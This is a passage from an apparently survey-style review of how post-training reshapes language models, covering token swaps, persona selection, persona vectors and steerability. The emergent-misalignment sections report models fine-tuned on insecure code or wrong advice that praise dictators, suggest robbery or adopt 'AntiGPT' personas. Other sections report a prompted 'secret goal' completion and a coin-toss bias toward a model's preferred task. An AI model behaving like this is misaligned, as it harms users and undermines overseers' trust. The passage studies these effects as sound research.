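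Swapping tokens between models measures how much the differences between them matter. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained on verifiable rewards by different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The base and trained models had nearly identical next-token distributions at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. The team then generated solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME with one model, but drew the next token from the other wherever the two distributions clearly differed.

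| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | Under 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens therefore accounted for essentially all of the improvement. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that replacing a small set of tokens in a base model's output raises the base model's accuracy to the trained model's.

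Most of the base model's tokens that spoiled a solution looked reasonable. Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would count those top-three positions as unshifted or marginal, so even a change classed as minor can affect whether the solution is right. The swaps don't show that the base model could have found the better tokens by itself, because the trained model was needed to locate the positions and supply the tokens.

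#### How far a change to the last step goes

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that post-training only restyles a model's output. They trained only the final layer of the base Llama 2 models to reproduce the chat versions' probabilities. This layer turns the result of all the earlier layers into a score for each token. If the hypothesis were correct, training it should have been enough to match the chat models.

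The adjusted models matched the chat versions on safety and toxicity. On average, they achieved 78 per cent of the chat versions' gain on TruthfulQA but only 58 per cent on school mathematics. The adjusted 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.0 per cent of the mathematics problems, roughly midway between the base model and the chat version. With Lin and colleagues' prompt, the base model solved only 4.9 per cent.

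The pastry problem mentioned earlier shows that a model can change its style and still make mistakes. The adjusted model had learned to begin with "To find the total cost" and to work step by step, but it still wrote $894 instead of $694. At that first digit in the chat model's solution, the base model's first choice was 8 and the chat model's was 6. A count of shifted tokens would weight this digit the same as the opening "To".

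Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead take the remaining gap to show that changing the last layer is a poor way to get at what the model learned in pretraining. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what the last layer can extract, and they found that other ways of adapting Olmo 3 7B reached higher mathematics scores with much less added information. *Represented but misread* adds that, in two models with checkpoints from each stage, changes in the early layers altered how the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text.

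The same researchers also measured how post-training changes the amount of added information a model needs. To reach its best score on GSM8K, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed an added program of about 5 million bits, or roughly 600 kilobytes. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had thus already produced most of the improvement that the longer program would otherwise provide. Part of that improvement may come from practice on similar problems, since Olmo 3's post-training data included GSM8K's training set.

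### Reasoning models

Reasoning models don't fit the pattern Lin and colleagues found as neatly. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's first choice for the next token differed from the token in solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20 per cent early in the response, then rose to about 30 per cent and stayed there. The rate between an ordinary chat model and its base model, by contrast, fell and remained low.

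The difference in size could explain some of this disagreement, but probably not most of it. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data, had a low rate of disagreement with the large one from the start.

The disagreements were still largely about style, with "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" among the most common words. The disagreement rate was about 40 per cent at the beginnings of sentences and dropped to about 15 per cent within a few tokens. Because this pattern recurs with each new sentence, one well-chosen phrase at the start of a response would probably not be enough to imitate a reasoning model. Li and colleagues used the pattern to save computation by having a large reasoning model write the first few tokens of sentences and a weaker model finish them. This kept 86 to 100 per cent of the large model's performance on four tests.

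The number of tokens that change also depends on the kind of training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3 14B Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed the ranks of relatively few tokens, mostly logical words such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions changed many more, including words irrelevant to the mathematics. The fine-tuned model's IFEval score also fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0.

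This is likely because fine-tuning trains the model to copy another model's wording throughout, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on text it already tends to write. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' categories to reasoning and mathematics, also reports much smaller changes from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning. Post-training therefore does not always change only a small share of tokens.

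Agreement also falls slightly as problems get harder. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026), a base model and a reference model had the same first choice at 93.1 per cent of positions on the easiest problems and 90.8 per cent on the hardest. Even this small drop could have a large effect on accuracy. The Qwen team raised the base model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from about 5 per cent to more than 14 per cent by changing 1.5 per cent of its tokens.

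## Does post-training select existing behaviour or add new behaviour?

When a chat model writes a word that the base model ranked second, post-training has only moved probability to something that was already likely. The origin of a whole pattern of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or working through a competition problem, is harder to determine. On the selection view, pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many different characters, and post-training makes one of them the default. On the alternative view, post-training also creates behaviour the base model could not have produced.

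Andreas and janus, a pseudonymous writer, proposed versions of the selection view in 2022. Marks and colleagues credit them and several later writers in the persona selection model, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The argument starts from the observation that, to continue a story well, a model has to predict what the characters would do. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference.

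Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for any character a model has learned to write during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In post-training, the model is trained on many dialogues in which one persona, the Assistant, replies to a user. This refines the model's representation of that persona, and users of a chat product mostly read what the model predicts the Assistant would write. On this view, post-training can change the Assistant a good deal, as long as it draws on characters from the pretraining text.

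A post-trained model can apparently still draw on stock AI characters from its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal for a dangerous AI in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that Anthropic's post-training encouraged this goal. Those opening words led the model to name a secret goal, so the output isn't evidence that Claude has one.

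### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A stricter claim is that fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. In the hidden-context account of prompting, a prompt is evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing. If fine-tuning works this way, a training example is also evidence, and training on a reply makes the model give more weight to the kinds of writer who would have produced it.

Suppose a model gives three characters the starting probabilities in the table and is then trained on code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for.

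| Character | Before | Chance of adding the flaw | After one example | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious programmer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.24 | Near 0 |
| Careless programmer | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Malicious programmer | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

If the user had asked for insecure code, each of the three characters might have written it with probability 0.90. The examples would then give no evidence about which character was writing, and the characters' probabilities would stay at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 however many examples the model was trained on.

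These results depend heavily on the numbers in the third column. If careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious ones, careless programmers would remain four times as likely as malicious ones however long training continued, and the model would become sloppy instead of malicious. Nobody knows the true figures for the pretraining text, so a defender of the view could probably have explained either outcome afterwards.

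Another result that Marks and colleagues cite is harder to explain in both ways. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also wrote that the United States has 38 states. The obvious link is that a nineteenth-century writer might do both.

The selection view can be true even if post-training is not strictly Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating determines exactly how much each example should change the probabilities, but the effect of a real training step also depends on the learning rate and on what else the same parameters do. The strict Bayesian claim also implies that a finished chat model is still purely a predictor of text, with updated probabilities for who is writing, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong.

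### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence for selection comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

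The misconduct largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. According to Marks and colleagues, it also disappears when the user's prompts explicitly request insecure code, a method called inoculation prompting. The code hardly changes in these experiments, so the difference must come from its context. The selection view predicts this, since writing bad code on request is weak evidence about a person's character. But a simpler explanation may be that the model learned to misbehave only after a request of that kind, and the test questions contained none.

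Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the effect was limited to code. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers for each field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set at a time and graded its replies to 44 prompts that might elicit malicious or unethical answers.

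Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, perhaps because training on obvious errors also led to absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

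Wang and colleagues found the same spread when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, instead of training it on written wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the training could not have specified a malicious character in detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represented one. After training, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

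The change was also easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and the same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore reverse the broad change in character while leaving some of the narrow habit of writing insecure code. The change in character behaves much as the selection view predicts, but the coding habit looks more like ordinary learning.

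All of these experiments began with models that had already been post-trained. The results show that a little further training can replace one character with another, but they are weaker evidence about how the Assistant first became the default.

### Characters inside the network

If a malicious character from pretraining explains these results, we should be able to find traces of it inside the model. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, which are directions in the space of activations. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text so that it would pick up features that matter for ordinary documents.

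Researchers compared a model's features before and after training it on wrong answers. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test prompts. They then added each one to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

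Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. It can therefore do so before the model's answers become misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the idea more directly, by removing a small set of directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. These directions are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training and exist in the model before any of it. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7 per cent of responses misaligned, compared with 0.0 per cent when the directions were removed throughout. Adding the directions to a model that had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much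 as 45.4 per cent. Removing the directions from the parameter updates instead of the activations left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in text. They found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and replies generated from the same content did.

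This result fits the selection view if the format determines whose character the text describes. A model learns from a story about a villain what villains are like, while a villainous reply to a user's request suggests that the Assistant is a villain. However, language models wrote the training data that worked, and machine-written text differs from web pages in more than format.

Other researchers have found directions for single traits, called persona vectors. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when its responses show a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and its average when they don't. Marks and colleagues report that these vectors respond to a prompt that asks for the trait, to examples of it and to training on it. They take this as evidence that training can act like conditioning, because both seem to work through the same representation. The vector for "evil"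 breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to pretraining text on those subjects.

#### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant lies among other characters. They instructed three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role.

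In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction with dreamy or fantastical characters such as bards at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 3 per cent of the range from the evaluator end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27 per cent from either end. Lu and colleagues then defined an Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over the other roles.

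Moving a model along this axis changes which character it writes. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Even without steering, all three models drifted away from the Assistant during long conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI, but stayed close to it while helping with code.

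Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis to find out whether post-training had created it. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and sampled 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering toward the Assistant made the models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. It also made them complete "I would describe myself as" more often with words like "friendly" and "kind".

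The direction already had a related meaning before post-training, but it concerned helpful people. Lu and colleagues think the association with being an AI came later. They calculated the direction from the chat models, so its effect on the base models doesn't show that those models already contained a complete Assistant, only that post-training built on a distinction they already made.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that changing the weight of different characters can't fully explain emergent misalignment, and proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters. It tests this by comparing how models answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing a variety of people, before and after training on insecure code. If training had only changed which character the model plays by default, the model should still be able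 to play the others as well as before.

### Effects outside the Assistant's turn

The coin-toss test described earlier is hard to reconcile with strict conditioning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the user's coin land on the side that led to its preferred task 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent of the time, while its base model showed no such preference. Marks and colleagues swapped heads and tails in half of the 50 versions, so a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result.

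If post-training had only taught the model what the Assistant is like, the user's coin should still have landed on either side equally often. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may show up in whatever the model writes, including other people's words. The model may have learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the network itself may have acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. The first explanation requires only a small change to the selection view, but the last would be a serious exception to it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The notebook that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote after a bare request for a poem about cats is some evidence against the last, because it shows no sign of the model pursuing a goal outside a chat.

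Post-training could also add a new mechanism that chooses among characters the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies. Or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the rule for switching between them is new.

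Comparisons of features suggest that post-training mostly reuses existing features but also adds some. Marks and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the chat version, so most features keep their meaning. A small number, under 1 per cent in one study, appear only after post-training. These tend to concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, and the markers of the chat template. They could still be important, just as changing a small share of tokens can decide whether a solution is correct. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case current methods would make reuse look more common than it is.

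### Reinforcement learning and many attempts

A persona explains tone, values and willingness to help more easily than it explains skill at mathematics. For reasoning models, researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that some researchers take this result and the fall in entropy during training as a sign that reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning the base model already had.

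If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test, while the trained version always solves half of them and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

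The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems over many attempts. A crossover like this is good evidence that training has made some solutions rarer, but weaker evidence that it has added nothing. The trained model could solve a few problems that the base model never solves, lose a larger number of others, and still have a lower total. Researchers therefore have to compare the two models problem by problem.

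The training method also affects how well a model does over many attempts. In Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a model trained to keep several strategies in balance outperformed models trained by ordinary methods, and its advantage was much larger at 128 attempts than at one. Because the comparison was with other trained models, it doesn't show that the model could do more than its base model. But usual training methods probably cause some of the losses at high numbers of attempts, and better methods could avoid them.

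Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning brings large improvements even when the model is allowed many attempts, and conclude that it can produce reasoning the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* supports this view with theory and experiments. It argues that training makes the model better at simple steps it could already sometimes do, and that the model then combines these steps into long solutions that were missing before.

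Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about six times in a million attempts, so it has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem in 35 per cent of attempts.

The same training can be described as sharpening existing behaviour if we count individual steps, or as creating new behaviour if we count finished solutions. A base model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so saying that a solution was "already there" means little without a minimum probability or a maximum number of attempts.

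Counting correct final answers can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 63 per cent chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. To show that a base model could already solve a problem, researchers need to check that at least one of its correct attempts contains valid reasoning.

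### How to tell selection from new learning

Marks and colleagues say researchers understand very poorly how far post-training only draws out existing abilities, and they cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that new skills are hard to add through post-training. In a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, small pretrained models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

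However, the main result of that second study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, suggests that fine-tuning selects existing behaviour for many tasks. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Changing a hundred parameters in a large network leaves little room to store a new skill, so much of what fine-tuning usually achieves must rely on skills that were already present. The number of parameters a task needs might therefore help to identify the exceptions, where fine-tuning does add new behaviour.

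The test score before training can't identify them, because a hidden ability and a missing one can both produce a score near zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs on the way to its final score. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is the sum of the differences:

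EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 nats on some task and end at 0.2. The first drops to 0.3 after one example and to 0.2 after the second, so its excess description length is 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 nats. The second model's loss falls linearly over 1,000 examples, for a total of about 900 nats. Both models improve by the same amount, but the first needs far less information from the training examples to do so.

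*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Drawing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. These results fit Vergara-Browne and colleagues' finding that about half a kilobyte brought out most of Olmo 3's performance on school mathematics.

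The measure still needs careful interpretation. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the expected answer format. That early gain is little evidence that it can do the task, so researchers have to look at what happens afterwards. The total also depends on the training algorithm, and an inefficient one could make an ability the model already had look new.

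Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. If the Assistant draws on characters in that data, altering the characters should alter the Assistant, even with the same post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data made the post-trained assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Researchers could also test whether post-training teaches a particular skill by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data and repeating the post-training. If the model learned the skill just as quickly without that text, that would be strong evidence that post-training taught it.

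## Can a narrowed model still give the other answers when asked?

Suppose two chat models answer nearly every request for a dinner recipe with a meat dish. When a user adds that she is vegan, one switches to lentils and the other suggests chicken again. With the first model, she only has to write one extra sentence, but with the second she can't get what she needs. Most measures of variety don't distinguish these models because they use prompts that contain no information about the user.

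Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective unless the prompt asks for another. Steerability is how reliably the model adopts a perspective the prompt asks for. A model whose default has collapsed can still be fully steerable.

### Training toward one side of a value

To test whether training damages both, Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, one from each end of a cultural-value dimension. One dimension is comfort with uncertainty, which can affect whether a traveller plans a trip in detail or leaves the itinerary open. The other five are deference to authority, individual autonomy versus group loyalty, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint.

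They trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, for twelve runs per method and setting. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama 3.1. The training data excluded all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics.

At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the held-out questions in three ways:

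- **Default:** the prompt named no perspective.
- **Steering:** the prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it above every other consideration. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right answer for each side in turn.
- **Recognition:** the prompt gave the same description but asked which answer matched it. Again, the model had to be right for both sides.

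They also removed the answer options and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate free-text replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 3.1. Its last column shows the effect of a second round of training, which used only recognition questions.

| Measure on held-out questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
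| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: following instructions (7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default started at exactly 50 per cent because the runs toward opposite ends cancelled out. This default changed first, reaching the trained side on nearly all questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to disappear. It was 27 per cent after 48 updates and 0.7 per cent after 1,314. The results for work and family were almost the same as for the other topics, so Llama had learned a general preference rather than just answers to particular questions. However, GPT-4 wrote all the CDEval questions, and their shared style may have made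 that preference easier to learn.

DPO separated the two effects more clearly. Dierking and colleagues define β inversely, so their β of 20 is a penalty strength of 0.05 in the formulas given earlier. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every strength they tried, but its steerability stayed above 80 per cent at a strength of 2 and fell below 25 per cent at 0.05. A developer could therefore have used the stronger penalty to get the same default and still left users much more able to get other answers when they asked.

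With RLHF, Llama chose the trained side by default 52 per cent of the time at a penalty strength of 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 92 per cent at 0.001. As with DPO, multiple-choice steerability fell faster under weaker penalties. In free text, the length of training mattered more than the penalty strength, and some models with stronger penalties ended up less steerable than those with the weakest. The free-text results are hard to interpret because the judge rejected about a third of the replies as malformed at some settings. Training calculated the reward and the penalty over only the two answer options, so neither prevented probability from moving to unrelated text.

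### Does the model fail to recognise the other answer?

A model that gives the wrong answer may have failed to recognise which answer the user asked for, or may have recognised it but not given it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures came with a recognition failure on the same question. The recovery after recognition training also suggests that the two failures are linked, since that training contained no instructions to adopt a perspective. The researchers don't claim to have shown that one failure causes the other, and they note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording.

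"Failure to recognise" may be too strong. A model that guessed each time would be right for both sides on 25 per cent of questions. Llama was right for both on only 11 per cent, which suggests that it usually picked the trained side's answer whatever description it received. It may have learned to choose that answer whenever the two options appeared, even when the prompt asked a different question about them.

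The free-text replies support this reading. When the fine-tuned Llama was asked to argue for the side it was trained against, its replies averaged 5.12, compared with 6.28 before fine-tuning. They followed the instruction less closely but still leaned toward the requested side, even though the same model almost never chose that side's answer from a list.

A second experiment also gives evidence against a close link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained models on political survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model followed both groups' positions on 46 per cent of questions but passed the recognition test on 13 per cent. Training on one group's answers lowered steerability to 31 per cent but raised recognition to 33 per cent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 per cent,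 and the model's default answer stayed on the trained side 90 per cent of the time.

Whatever the explanation, a short round of training restored the ability to give the other answers. This usually left the default in place, although in one of the twelve Llama runs the trained side's share fell to 35 per cent. Each setting had only one run per dimension and side, so the differences between individual runs may be partly due to chance.

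### Preference data with dissent

Real preference data is rarely unanimous, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after flipping the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of training questions. At the weakest penalty, Llama chose the majority's side by default 93 per cent of the time with 25 per cent flipped, essentially the same as with none flipped. This fell to 70 per cent with 45 per cent flipped.

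With 25 per cent of the labels flipped, the minority's preferences were largely lost before reinforcement learning began. The reward models scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, including most of those with flipped labels. With 45 per cent flipped, the typical difference in reward was 0.01 or less, but reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can turn even a small difference into a clear preference. Random flips are a simple stand-in for dissent, though. Real groups tend to disagree about particular subjects, and a reward model might learn that pattern instead of favouring the majority on every subject.

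### Setting a target for the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers decide how often each perspective should appear by default. Let p(s) be the share of a model's responses to a prompt that express perspective s, and q(s) the share the developer wants. They add a second penalty, here with strength κ, to the RLHF objective:

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ KL(p ‖ q)

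At the optimum, the share of each perspective is proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, where α = κ / (κ + β)

Here p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce for view s. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one view 98 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and the developer wants an even split. If κ equals β, the shares become 87.5 and 12.5 per cent. If κ is nine times β, they become about 60 and 40 per cent. The new penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among responses that express the same view, higher rewards still raise a response's probability exactly as they do under ordinary RLHF.

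The model also still gives the less rewarded view when β is tiny. With an even target, κ = 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the best rewards on each side, the more rewarded view's share approaches 52.5 per cent as β falls to zero, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would approach 100 per cent.

They tested a practical version in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded answers on one side of one dimension and set a target mix of answers for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's probability rose from 43 to 97 per cent, while the KL divergence from the target mix for deference to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral.

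The practical version matches the mix of answers across all relevant prompts, not for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target by always giving one side's answer to some questions and the other side's answer to the rest, and a user who asked the same question ten times might never see the alternative. The same judge model rated the answers in training and testing. The method changes only the model's default behavior, and the researchers have not yet tested whether it preserves steerability.

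### Steering ordinary chat models

Commercial developers train on many objectives at once, including following instructions, so their models may be far easier to steer than these deliberately one-sided ones. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 70-item political questionnaire, then repeated it with twelve system prompts describing political personas, from moderate to extreme.

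Without a persona, all seven models leaned progressive on social questions. With a hardline authoritarian persona, all seven moved to the authoritarian side, and their average score on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty) fell from about 56 to 6. The choice of persona explained 88 per cent of the variation in economic answers and 93 per cent in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3 per cent. The personas were designed to be far apart, which inflates the first two figures, and the models had to pick one label per item. Even so, the results show that these models could still leave their defaults when given a persona.

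Bućan and colleagues attribute the larger shifts toward authoritarian and right-wing positions to the models' starting points, which were further from those ends of the scales. That doesn't fully explain the results on the authority scale. From a starting score of 56, the models moved nearly 90 per cent of the way to the authoritarian end, but a radical libertarian persona moved them only about two thirds of the way to the libertarian end.

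These personas are familiar political types, and models seem to have more trouble with unusual ones. The models in the political test rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, even when prompted for both. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were on average 9.7 per cent less steerable towards personas whose traits don't usually go together than towards those whose traits do.

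*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to particular people and unfamiliar patterns. In one task, a model is given some of a person's survey answers and has to predict the next one. Across three model families, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Post-training had therefore damaged learning from examples only when the model had to set aside its usual expectations.

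Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. For respondents to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Much of the decline there was due to overconfidence, as in the calibration studies. When Sorensen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base models on many tasks with varied answers, the resulting models matched or beat the base models' accuracy on unseen tasks in 13 of 15 comparisons.

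Reinforcement learning can also improve steerability if the reward depends on it. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards was particularly effective at getting models to reflect a stated perspective and did better than fine-tuning on written reasoning.

A model may also be able to describe a range of opinion that it rarely produces. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked models how groups of people would answer questions. Post-trained models predicted the groups' answers better when they stated percentages than when the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Still, the best of 45 models scored only 40.80 on a scale where 0 is as good as assuming an even split and 100 is perfect. Instruction tuning improved predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened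 them where people were divided.

### When the other answers should stay rare

Users often need a narrow default. Most people who ask for a recipe don't state their diet, but the model still has to suggest something. False answers, like the earlier example of muscle turning into fat, should stay rare.

Researchers who want models to represent more views accept such limits. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three aims: presenting a range of views, adopting a specified view, and matching the spread of views in a population. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the first aim as covering the defensible answers to a disputed question, and would let users choose a perspective only "within safe boundaries".

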